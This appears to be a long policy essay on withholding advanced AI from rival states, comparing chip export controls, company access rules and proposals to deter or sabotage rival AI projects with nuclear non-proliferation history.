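A supplier can judge a government correctly and still regret the sale, because that government may be replaced. In 1967 Iran took possession of a research reactor that the United States had supplied under Atoms for Peace, according to AP's *US–Iran nuclear timeline*. Shah Mohammad Reza Pahlavi, an authoritarian ruler but an American ally, wanted a large nuclear industry, and American universities helped train his engineers. In 1979 a revolution replaced him with a theocracy that regarded the United States as its greatest enemy.

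The reactor originally ran on weapons-grade American fuel, which the United States stopped supplying after the revolution. Argentina later adapted it to use uranium enriched to just under 20%. In 2010 Iran said it was enriching uranium to that level itself because it needed fuel for the reactor. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (June 2026) noted that inspectors could not monitor the reactor's shielded work rooms, so they could not rule out work on separating plutonium there.

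The American sale mattered less to Iran's nuclear programme than the enrichment equipment from A. Q. Khan's network. But the reactor and training that Washington had intended for the Shah gave the new government a base to build on.

This risk grows with time. If a friendly government has a 2% chance each year of being replaced by a hostile one, the chance of that happening within 20 years is about 33%. An AI chip sold today will be obsolete long before then, but the skills that engineers gain by using it and the data centres that house it may last much longer than the chip.

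South Africa, by contrast, gave up its nuclear weapons. Its apartheid government secretly built six bombs in the 1970s and 1980s. President F. W. de Klerk ordered them destroyed after he took office in 1989, and South Africa joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. De Klerk announced in 1993 that the bombs had existed, a year before Nelson Mandela won the country's first democratic election.

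The usual explanation for South Africa's disarmament is that it no longer needed nuclear weapons. Sagan describes a near-consensus among scholars that governments seek nuclear weapons when they face a serious military threat they cannot meet any other way, and otherwise do without them. By 1989 Cuban troops were leaving Angola and Soviet power was fading. De Klerk also wanted to end South Africa's isolation, and many people suspect that his government did not want to leave the bombs to a Black-led one. If so, the government's racial views helped bring about disarmament, which makes it hard to treat the episode as a simple victory for better values.

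The danger remained after South Africa dismantled its bombs, because the country kept the highly enriched uranium. In November 2007, armed intruders broke into the Pelindaba site where it was stored, but they did not reach it.

### Force against Iran's nuclear programme

The United States decided not to bomb China's nuclear sites in 1964, but it has repeatedly bombed Iran's since June 2025. The results of those strikes matter beyond the Middle East because some strategists now propose threatening to sabotage rival AI projects.

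Iran agreed in 2015 to limit its uranium enrichment in return for sanctions relief. President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in 2018, and Iran began to abandon the limits the next year. In April 2021 it started enriching uranium to 60%, a short technical step from the 90% usual in weapons. In July 2022 an adviser to Iran's supreme leader said the country could make a bomb but had not decided whether to. The United States changed its policy first, so a deal can fail because the government changes in the country denying the technology, as well as in the country being denied it.

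On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its inspection obligations. Israel attacked the next day, and the United States struck three nuclear sites on 22 June. According to the IAEA, the attacks affected seven declared facilities that had contained nuclear material. Just before the war Iran had an estimated 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60%, of which inspectors had verified 432.9. At about 42 kilograms per bomb, the agency's usual yardstick, that would be enough for ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. Inspectors lost most of their knowledge of Iran's nuclear material because of the attacks, and a year later the agency could not say how much of the uranium was left or where it was. Satellite pictures had shown regular traffic at the entrance to tunnels in Isfahan where Iran had stored some of the uranium.

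Iran suspended cooperation with the agency in July 2025. It agreed to new inspection procedures in September but abandoned them in November after the board passed another resolution against it. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, two days after a round of talks in Geneva. A ceasefire took effect in early April. In June, Trump said Iran had agreed to let Americans help recover its buried nuclear material after the war, according to Xinhua's *Trump says US, Iran to jointly dig out Iran's buried nuclear material* (2026). AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026) reported that a draft agreement later that month would have required Iran to at least dilute its enriched uranium in return for a sanctions waiver.

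By late November the uranium was still unaccounted for. On 9 September the IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years (Murphy, 2026). The United States launched new strikes on 7 November, and two days later *Iran says its enriched uranium will stay in the country* (International Business Times, 2026) reported that Iran had refused to send its stockpile abroad. Iran told the agency it would not discuss inspections while Trump was threatening its nuclear sites (AP, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed*, 2026). Inspectors have been able to visit only the Bushehr power station, which runs on Russian fuel.

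The attacks may also have changed what Iran wants. Members of its parliament have debated a new nuclear doctrine. The chairman of its national security committee said on 23 November that parliament was ready to pass an emergency law to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Парламент Ирана готов в экстренном порядке принять закон о выходе из договора* (2026). This may be a bargaining tactic, and parliament does not control nuclear policy. But a government that was repeatedly attacked while it had no bomb has a stronger motive to get one.

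The case for force depends on what would have happened otherwise. The strikes damaged enrichment plants that Iran might have used to build a bomb by now, and as of early December 2026 there is no sign that it has one. But Iraq's history is a reason not to count that as success too soon. After Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981, Saddam Hussein greatly expanded a secret weapons programme, and it took the 1991 Gulf War and years of inspections to end it.

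### Whether the public would restrain a democracy

The United States, a democracy, is the only country that has used nuclear weapons in war. People who would trust it with a decisive technology often assume that it would not use nuclear weapons again in similar circumstances, partly because voters would object. Sagan and his fellow political scientist Benjamin Valentino tested this assumption with a survey experiment in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017).

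In 2015, Sagan and Valentino asked a representative sample of Americans to imagine that Iran had attacked an American aircraft carrier, killing 2,403 people, the number who died at Pearl Harbor. In the scenario, the United States had invaded Iran, and the war had stalled. The president could continue towards Tehran, with 20,000 American soldiers expected to die, or drop a nuclear bomb on Mashhad, Iran's second-largest city, to shock its government into surrender. Sagan and Valentino told some respondents that the bomb would kill 100,000 civilians and others that it would kill two million.

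About 56% preferred the nuclear strike when it would kill 100,000 people, and about 48% when it would kill two million. In both groups, roughly 60% said they would approve if the president ordered the strike. In another group, which could choose a peace settlement that left Iran's supreme leader as a religious figurehead without political power, about 40% still preferred the strike.

Approving a strike on a city in a survey is easier than carrying one out, and respondents had only the options that the researchers gave them. Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery, in *The Stopping Power of Norms* (2020), repeated part of the experiment and found that support for the strike fell when they first asked people about the ethics or legality of targeting civilians. Leaders would also hear from lawyers, generals and allies. Still, the survey results make it hard to rely on the public as the main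 safeguard.

Elections may impose some restraint. *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge* (Salem, 2026) reports that after Trump's party did badly in the November 2026 midterms, he gave his clearest sign yet that diplomacy could avert another major round of fighting with Iran. But the new strikes on Iran came within days of the vote. An American president can order a nuclear launch without anyone else's consent, so voters could punish the decision only after the launch.

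## How governments and companies now decide who is denied AI

The United States makes most of the rules on who may buy advanced AI chips, because American companies design the best ones. Its officials judge buyers by combining several lists, including some older ones created for other purposes.

| American list or rule | Whom it covers | What it mainly sorts by |
|---|---|---|
| Country Group D:5 | Countries under an American arms embargo | A mixture of rivalry, repression and civil war |
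| Foreign adversaries | In 2021, five countries and Venezuela's Maduro government | Hostile conduct towards the United States |
| Entity List | Named companies, institutes and people | Conduct, or the risk of diversion |
| AI Diffusion Rule (January 2025, never enforced) | Nearly every country, in three tiers | Closeness to the United States |
| Remote access rule (November 2026) | Data centres serving firms from D:5 countries or Macau, and buyers in five other countries | Rivalry and the risk of diversion |

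### Embargoed countries, adversaries and listed firms

Country Group D:5 matters most for AI chips. Johnson reported that its members include China, Cuba, Iran, Libya, North Korea and Sudan. Haiti and the Central African Republic have also long been in the group because of coups and civil wars. Haiti may therefore come under the same chip rule as China, although it is not generally considered an ideological rival.

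China's place in the group goes back to 1989, when the United States stopped selling it arms after the killings around Tiananmen Square. That judgement about repression at home now supports chip controls that American officials have justified on military grounds. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) gave the controls' aim as keeping China from technology that would modernise its armed forces in threatening ways.

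"Foreign adversary" is a narrower category, which the Commerce Department applied in January 2021 to China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and the government of Nicolás Maduro in Venezuela. The department defined an adversary by serious or long-running conduct against American security, without mentioning communism or dictatorship. All six governments were authoritarian, but so were dozens of others it left out. The category mostly affects what Americans may buy from these countries, such as Chinese software for cars, so it has less influence than D:5 on who gets AI chips.

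The US Commerce Department's Entity List names organisations and people that American exporters need a licence to supply, and officials usually refuse to grant one. The list began in 1997 with concerns about weapons of mass destruction, but its scope has grown. In October 2019 the department added 28 Chinese organisations, including police bodies in Xinjiang and the AI companies SenseTime and Megvii, for their part in repressing the Uyghurs. In 2021 it added NSO Group, an Israeli company that had supplied spyware to governments that used it against journalists and activists.

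Of all American controls, these human-rights listings come closest to a judgement of values, but they are based on what a firm did, so they can apply to firms from democracies. A firm can also be removed from the list if it changes its conduct. The department listed Sandvine, a Canadian company, in February 2024 because Egypt had used its equipment to censor the internet. Sandvine began pulling out of dozens of countries and reorganised its business, and the department removed it that October. Companies in a D:5 country have no comparable way to get the country removed from that group through their own actions.

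Officials can also list a firm for what it might do. On 23 November 2026, the Commerce Department announced it was adding Megaspeed, a Singapore-based computing company, and six related firms to the Entity List. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) quotes the official reason as a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diversion. The department did not find that any diversion had occurred, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Liang's *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (2026) reports that investigations in Singapore and the United States were still under way.

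A firm on the US Entity List can get round the restrictions by buying through a subsidiary. In September 2025 the Commerce Department extended them to companies at least half owned by listed firms. Weeks later, during a trade truce with China, its Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended the extension for a year. The suspension is hard to explain except as bargaining, since the subsidiaries had not become safer.

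### Three tiers of country

In its last week, in January 2025, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have divided the world into three tiers. Companies from the top tier, made up of the United States and 18 allies including Japan, Germany and Taiwan, would have been able to buy chips almost freely. The bottom tier, made up of the D:5 countries and Macau, would have received almost none. Most of the remaining countries would have been able to import about 50,000 advanced chips each until 2027, not counting small orders and sales to companies that had met security conditions.

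The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) listed mass surveillance among the dangers of AI in the wrong hands. But the middle tier put democracies such as Switzerland, India and Poland alongside Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Every member of the top tier was a democracy, so democratic values may have been required for full trust, but they were not enough. NATO membership was not enough either, since Poland and Portugal were both members and in the middle tier.

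The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, complaining that the rule had demoted dozens of friendly countries to second-class status. It formally repealed the rule in November 2026. The repeal also removed the export classification for AI model weights, as the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) points out. The United States therefore has detailed standing rules for chips but no equivalent for the models trained on them.

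### The November 2026 rule on rented computing power

For years, Chinese companies that could not buy American chips could legally rent them abroad. The Commerce Department advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) narrows this gap. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides a large amount of computing power to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau. Officials will decide each application on its merits. The text refers to models that could help with weapons, cyber-espionage and disinformation.

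"Large" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H200 performs about 1,980 trillion eight-bit operations per second, so it counts for about 15,800 units, and the limit is around 760 of these chips. Developers train frontier models on many thousands, so the rule also covers a good deal of ordinary commercial computing.

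Morrison Foerster explain that data centres sharing work as one system count together, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by spreading the work over several sites. A data centre that takes on Chinese customers after buying its chips also needs a licence. Data centres already serving Chinese customers above the limit have until mid-February 2027 to get one. The rule exempts commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose videos for social network users.

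The rule applies to customers based on where they are headquartered. In May 2026 the department had already confirmed that its older controls on chip sales apply to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad (*BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026). A Chinese cancer-research firm renting 1,000 chips in Frankfurt falls under the new rule, just as a Chinese missile designer would. Officials can treat the two differently when they review the applications, but only if they can tell them apart.

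The official text of the rule's second part names Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to these countries because the department sees a higher than normal risk of diversion there. The stated reason does not concern the beliefs of any of the five governments, and Brazil and Indonesia are large democracies. Singapore replied that it does not condone companies using their ties to it to evade other countries' laws, while a Thai vice-minister promised closer scrutiny of data centres (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*).

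Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt in these five countries if they file the required reports, which *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes as monthly. An American cloud company can therefore install chips in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian university needs one. The exemption has a security reason, since American officials can investigate and punish an American company more easily, but it also gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones.

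### Why the Gulf monarchies get chips

The United States lifted the licence requirement for the UAE, a federation of monarchies without political parties, four months before Brazil and Singapore came under it. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, reported that the UAE government and approved companies, including the Abu Dhabi AI firm G42, could buy AI chips without a licence. The Commerce Department cited the UAE's help against Iran and its allies, including during the American and Israeli strikes that began in February. It also cited the UAE's position as America's largest trading partner in the Middle East and its investment of over $1 trillion in the United States.

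Saudi Arabia, an absolute monarchy, has also received chips. In November 2025 the department authorised Humain, the kingdom's state-backed AI company, and G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced processors each.

A country's record on aggression or human rights doesn't explain these decisions much better than its type of regime does. United Nations experts have reported credible evidence that the UAE supplied weapons to the Rapid Support Forces, a Sudanese militia that the United States has accused of genocide. The UAE denies supplying them. It has licence-free access to chips, while Sudan is among the embargoed countries.

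Some of the UAE's improved access does reflect a change in conduct. G42 once had close links to Chinese technology companies, including Huawei. Under American pressure, it agreed to remove Chinese equipment and sold its stakes in Chinese firms, and in April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it. The change was in G42's choice of partners, however, and nobody asked the UAE to hold elections.

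A supporter of the entente strategy could defend the sales by arguing that, if the Gulf states would otherwise build their data centres with Chinese equipment, selling them American chips keeps a larger share of the world's computing power within America's reach. The argument is reasonable, but it is about rivalry with China, and it conflicts with Amodei's advice to be cautious about very large data centres in non-democracies.

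### Changing the rule for China while China stays the same

American policy on selling Nvidia chips to China has reversed several times since the start of 2025. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had weakened to comply with earlier limits. In July it said it would allow them, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue. In December Trump said Nvidia could sell China the much more powerful H200 in return for 25%.

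The Bureau of Industry and Security's January 2026 rule, which put this into effect, limited case-by-case review to chips already on sale in the United States. Exporters also had to show that the sales would not leave American buyers short, and independent laboratories in the United States had to test the chips. These conditions protect American supply and help verify what the buyer gets, but none requires China to change how it treats its citizens or neighbours.

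The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 moved policy in the other direction, but not consistently. The next day, Arab News' *US approved sale of Nvidia, AMD chips to Chinese companies, FT reports* (2026) reported that Washington had approved sales to Chinese companies by Nvidia and its American competitor AMD. If the worry were only what Chinese firms might do with the computing power, selling them chips would be harder to justify than renting them access to chips, because a data centre in Malaysia can disconnect a Chinese customer that breaks the rules, but nobody in Washington can switch off an ordinary chip in Shanghai.

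China's form of government cannot explain these changes, because Xi Jinping and the Communist Party were in power throughout. Disagreements in Washington explain more. In *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 analysis from Rhodium Group, Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds describe two camps. One, which includes Anthropic, thinks AI may soon build its own successors and wants tight controls while America is ahead. The other, which includes Nvidia co-founder Jensen Huang, thinks controls would speed up Chinese self-reliance and that America gains more by keeping China dependent on American chips.

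Both camps want the United States to stay ahead of China but disagree about how. Someone could change sides because of new evidence about how fast AI improves itself, without changing their opinion of the Communist Party. Commercial pressure has also played a part. Rhodium Group mentions reports that the Commerce Department paused its investigation of Megaspeed after Nvidia's top lawyer contacted it, and delayed the listing for months.

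Values still have some influence. The United States would probably not have treated a democratic China as this kind of rival, and the 2019 human-rights listings are an exception to the pattern. But once a country counts as a rival, its usefulness, bargaining power and trade seem to decide how much it can buy.

### What AI companies refuse

Anthropic's rule of September 2025 excludes companies more than half owned by entities in China or other places where it does not offer its services. An ownership limit is easy to state but only roughly measures control. The rule allows a firm that is 49% Chinese-owned, even if the Chinese shareholder chooses its managers. It may also exclude a start-up in Singapore that Chinese exiles founded with money from China.

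Anthropic's stated worry, that authoritarian governments can compel firms to hand over data, also applies more widely than its rule. The company serves customers in Saudi Arabia and the UAE, whose governments could make similar demands. In the week it announced the rule, it also announced new funding from investors that included Qatar's sovereign wealth fund, although a minority investor cannot give Anthropic orders and Qatar has no AI industry comparable to China's. These decisions are consistent if the company's real target is authoritarian governments that are also serious AI competitors, which is how Amodei ranks them.

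OpenAI's published list of countries where it offers its services excludes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. In July 2024 it began blocking developers who had been connecting to its models from unsupported countries. Microsoft said at the time that eligible customers in China could still use OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud service. OpenAI has described its programme for helping other countries build data centres as a way to spread "democratic AI". The first partnership it announced under that programme, in May 2025, was with the UAE.

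Anthropic used a different test for Claude Mythos Preview, which it gave in April 2026 to organisations that maintain widely used software. The partners it named included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation, which supports the operating system that runs most of the world's servers. About 40 other organisations received access. Users with no important software to protect did not qualify, even if they were harmless and had good values.

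Nationality still mattered. The partners named at the launch were all American, and the ownership rule already excluded Chinese firms, including those whose software hundreds of millions of people use. Some of the benefit reached China anyway. When a partner fixes a flaw in Linux, anyone can install the fix, so a hospital in Wuhan becomes safer without access to the model.

### China's objection to ideological lines

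On 17 October 2023 the United States announced tighter chip controls. The next day Xi Jinping presented China's Global AI Governance Initiative, which opposes "drawing ideological lines" or forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries' development of AI. It asserts that all countries have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang told a conference in Shanghai that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and proposed a new international organisation for AI cooperation.

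American officials have replied in two ways that fit together poorly. The Commerce Department usually presents its controls as narrow security measures. Its Bureau of Industry and Security said when it announced the November rule that the United States wants the world to adopt American technology for legitimate commercial purposes. Vice President JD Vance was much more ideological in Paris in February 2025, when he warned other governments that partnering with authoritarian regimes on AI infrastructure would chain them to an "authoritarian master". The White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the United Nations that September that the United States rejected centralised global governance of AI altogether.

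China's complaint about ideology fits Vance's speech but is a poor description of the American rules. The United States supplies the UAE while requiring licences for Brazil, which a government drawing ideological lines would be unlikely to do. The Initiative's complaint about exclusive groups and technological monopolies is more accurate, because American controls do protect a lead.

China's Global AI Governance Initiative opposes drawing ideological lines to obstruct other countries from developing AI, but it does not treat access as an unconditional right. It calls for cooperation to stop terrorists, extremist forces and organised criminals from misusing AI, so it accepts that some actors should not have certain capabilities. China also imposes ideological restrictions at home. Since August 2023 its regulations have required public generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values",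 and it blocks ChatGPT. These restrictions make its objection look selective, but a country can object to an unfair rule abroad even if its own rules are worse.

### Listing by regime or by use

A government can deny advanced AI to everyone from a listed country, or it can try to block only dangerous uses. Refusing a whole country is simple to administer and hard to dispute at the border, but most of the people it turns away are harmless. It also misses dangerous buyers in other countries and firms from the listed country that hide who owns them.

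Controls on use avoid punishing a hospital for its government's behaviour. Their main weakness is that the same chip can analyse medical scans one day and simulate a weapon the next. The exemption for recommendation systems in the November rule has this problem. A data centre could rent chips to a Chinese video company to recommend videos, and the company could train a language model on them at night. To detect this, the supplier would have to examine what the chips were doing, which most customers would rather keep private.

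Whether a ban or a check on use does less harm depends on how well officials can detect misuse. If 1,000 companies in a listed country want chips and 50 would use them for weapons, a ban wrongly refuses the other 950. A check on use might wrongly refuse 5% of the harmless companies, or about 48, but it would also let some of the dangerous ones through. If supplying a dangerous company does 100 times as much harm as refusing a harmless one, the check is better than the ban only if it catches at least 41 of the 50. If it does only 10 times as much harm, the check is better even if it catches none of them.

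This favours broad bans for the most dangerous capabilities and checks on use for the rest. The 12-million-unit threshold is a rough attempt to do both, because it uses quantity as a sign of purpose and leaves small customers alone. Above the threshold, the case-by-case reviews depend on evidence about what the customer will really do. That evidence is especially hard for American officials to get in China, where they need the government's cooperation to inspect a buyer's premises.

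## Whether AI can be withheld as nuclear materials were

At Davos in January 2026, Dario Amodei said that selling American AI chips to China would be "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", according to Harvey's *Anthropic CEO Sounds Alarm* (2026). Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, wants to keep selling because he thinks restrictions could give the Chinese chipmaker Huawei a protected market, while licensed sales preserve American influence, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). Huang was making a general case for trade, but it suggests a reply to Amodei. Unlike a country that has bought a bomb, a country that relies on American chips has to go back to the seller for better ones every year or two.

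Both men have money at stake. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Ring of Global Compute and the Limits of Chip Export Controls* (2026) describes the Chinese market as massively lucrative for Nvidia, and Amodei's company competes with the Chinese firms that would use the chips.

Amodei's remark likens selling chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. China has had nuclear weapons since 1964, and even Althaus and colleagues, who class North Korea's rulers as fanatical, regard China's rulers as pragmatic. Some of the alarm therefore comes from the choice of North Korea as the buyer. A chip is also more like enriched uranium than a bomb, because it is a scarce input that skilled people can turn into something dangerous.

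### Uranium and AI chips compared

| Feature | Nuclear weapons | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce input | Highly enriched uranium or plutonium | Advanced chips and the machines that make them |
| Copying | Every bomb needs new material | Anyone who has the weights can copy them in hours |
| Civilian use | Narrow for weapons-grade material | Very wide, with the same chips and models |
| Detectability | Explosions are easy to detect, enrichment plants harder | Large data centres are visible, but their work is not |
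| Speed of change | Slow: a bomb built to a 1950s design would still deter | Fast: a model can fall behind within months |
| Whether possession deters | Yes, if some weapons would survive an attack | Unclear |

Nuclear weapons and advanced AI are most alike in their scarce inputs. Few countries can enrich uranium, and even fewer companies can make the best chips. Only ASML, a Dutch firm, sells the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. But a bomb requires a minimum amount of material, whereas a developer with half as many chips can still train a somewhat weaker model, or take longer to train an equal one. Smuggling therefore weakens chip controls without defeating them.

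AI differs most from nuclear materials in how easily it can be copied. The Chinese company Z.AI is working on a model with about three trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up its weights. At one byte each, they would fill three terabytes, which fits on a portable drive and takes less than seven hours to send over a one-gigabit connection. Unlike the theft of a bomb, copying weights leaves the owner with the original, so the owner may not notice.

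Civilian use makes AI harder to withhold than nuclear materials. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to 5% or less, so the nuclear powers could help other countries generate electricity while withholding bomb material. AI chips are harder to divide this way because many weak chips can do much of the computing of a few strong ones. Civilian demand is also large. More than 700 million people in China had used generative AI by June 2026, according to an official estimate in Tao's *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (2026), an article in the state-run Global Times.

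AI also changes much faster. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) summarises a finding by the evaluator METR that Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. At double the speed, a three-month delay leaves a country as far behind in ability as a six-month delay did before. A short delay therefore matters more, but a control also goes out of date sooner. Outsiders can't fully check the finding because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

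A nuclear arsenal deters because an attacker knows it exists and fears retaliation. AI might help a country retaliate through cyberattacks or drones, but an enemy may not know how good the country's models are, and demonstrating a cyberattack can teach the enemy how to block it.

### Chip controls for rogue actors, sabotage for great powers

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, adapts nuclear policy to AI. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit; Schmidt used to run Google; and Wang leads AI at Meta. Their plan treats terrorists and rogue states differently from great powers.

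Hendrycks and colleagues would deny rogue actors advanced AI. Governments would track advanced chips as they track enriched uranium, so that officials know where each one is and can stop smugglers. Developers would guard their model weights, because nobody can reverse a leak. Hendrycks and colleagues expect rival great powers to cooperate on this, since a terrorist with an engineered virus would threaten China as much as the United States.

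*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that one great power can't simply deny superintelligence to another. It describes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which a state that saw a rival about to gain overwhelming power through AI would sabotage the rival's project. The state would start with spying and covert interference, then move to cyberattacks and finally to physical attacks on data centres if necessary. Fear of sabotage would discourage each side from seeking such power.

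The threat doesn't depend on anyone's ideology. Hendrycks and Khoja point out in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that Russia would not be reassured by an American promise to use superintelligence peacefully. Even America's allies would have reason to worry, because they too would suffer if the United States lost control of its system. MAIM's threat also has to work before the weapon exists, whereas in nuclear deterrence a country first builds a weapon and then threatens to retaliate with it.

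Iskander Rehman of RAND and his colleagues object that the threat may not deter. A government that gives up its project loses it, and so does a government whose project is sabotaged, so it might as well try. The objection is easy to put in numbers. Let V be the value of succeeding, q the chance that sabotage stops the project, and K any further loss that sabotage causes. Stopping voluntarily is worth 0, and racing is worth

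(1 − q) × V − q × K

If K is zero, racing is never worse than stopping. If V is 100 and q is 90%, stopping is better only if K exceeds about 11. Hendrycks and Khoja reply, in effect, that K is well above zero. They argue that even a determined racer would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centres, which would slow its research, and that ignoring repeated warnings would justify stronger measures against it.

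Hendrycks and colleagues mainly want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their successors without human help. David Abecassis argues that this might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, which could be too quick for anyone to react. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections give months or years. Jason Ross Arnold worries that states can't see rivals' progress well enough, and Rehman and colleagues fear premature attacks based on poor intelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja say these dangers come from the race itself. They are partly right, but a government that has announced a policy of sabotage may find it harder to hold back when the evidence is poor.

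It is also hard to say when anyone has crossed the line. Rhodium Group describes AI's role in building new AI as a spectrum without a single threshold. METR, for example, attributes more than half of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI doing research, yet people still direct the work.

Hendrycks and Khoja compared MAIM to American attacks on Iran's nuclear programme. Those attacks look less successful than they did in September 2025, now that inspectors have lost track of Iran's enriched uranium. Sabotaging an AI project would have similar limits, since the engineers would survive and someone could have copied the weights elsewhere. Unlike Iran, China could also retaliate with nuclear weapons.

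The two halves of the plan are also in tension. Tight security keeps model weights from terrorists, but Hendrycks and Khoja want great powers to leave their projects exposed enough that rivals can still see and disrupt them.

### What a lead in compute is worth

Withholding AI by restricting chips works only if compute determines who has the best AI. Anthropic took that view in May 2026, writing that most gains in capability had historically come from using more compute, and that talent, data and algorithms were irrelevant without enough of it. The company cited a study's estimate that the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if it tightened its restrictions. Anthropic thought that tighter controls and action against distillation might together secure a lead of 12 to 24 months.

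In December, by contrast, Anthropic's own chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress, meaning methods that get more out of the same chips, has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years (Kaplan, 2026). Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

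About 16,000 H200 chips, running at 40% of their top eight-bit speed, could complete 10^26 operations in three months. That is not many chips by industry standards. The Saudi firm Humain and the Emirati firm G42 may each buy more than twice as many chips of a more powerful kind.

Both statements can still be true. Developers find better algorithms by running experiments, which need compute, and Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A company with 16,000 chips could therefore repeat a known method but would struggle to discover the next one. If so, chip controls hold back discovery more than imitation, and imitators can get help from published research, stolen secrets and distillation. The ChinAI newsletter essay *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* accuses Anthropic of unfounded confidence in its beliefs about the contest. Kaplan's account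 suggests that the May paper was too confident, at least about compute.

A rough formula shows how much time a compute advantage buys. Suppose both countries know the same methods, the leader has R times as much compute, and the laggard's effective compute (its chips multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms) grows by a factor of g each year. The laggard then reaches the leader's present level after

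ln R ÷ ln g years

With R at 11, the lead is about 21 months if g is 4 and about 12 months if g is 10. These figures roughly match Anthropic's range. Faster algorithmic progress shortens the lead that chips provide, because the side that is behind needs less time to make up for having fewer chips.

### How far behind the denied developers are

Measured gaps in late 2026 were much shorter than that. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka used benchmark scores to estimate that the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated a gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity.

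Neither figure directly measures the gap between the two countries. American companies have stronger models that they haven't released, which would make the true gap larger, but Chinese companies also keep some of their best models closed, which could make it smaller. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, put China about six months behind in January 2026, but that was an informal judgement, so it doesn't show that the gap halved during the year.

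Whether four years of American chip controls have worked depends on how good Chinese models would be without them, so a gap of three months does not by itself show that they have failed. There is some evidence that the controls are slowing Chinese companies down. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites people familiar with the matter who said that Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months, but expects to need a year or more if it loses all its rented computing power abroad. Z.AI missed its planned November 2026 release of its three-trillion-parameter model, and one of the sources said the new rule on remote computing could delay it until 2027.

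Other Chinese companies have publicly reported similar trouble. EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026) reports that Tencent announced a delay to its next model and Alibaba expects slower growth in its cloud business until 2028. Companies may blame American rules for delays with other causes, but they have little reason to tell investors they lack chips when they have enough. Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of getting controlled American chips "huge, really huge".

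Several forecasters therefore expect the gap to grow. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, puts the gap at up to nine months, and Tao cites a CNBC report that it could widen through 2027. Even the Chinese telecoms analyst Xiang Ligang told Tao that it could last for some time. Nobody in these reports expects China to drop out of the race. Chip controls seem able to delay a large and skilled rival by months, perhaps a year or more if officials enforce them well, but not to deny it the technology.

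### Distillation and smuggled chips

Chinese developers have also reduced their disadvantage through distillation, which means training their own models on the outputs of American ones. This has no nuclear equivalent, since information from someone who has enriched uranium is not enough to produce it.

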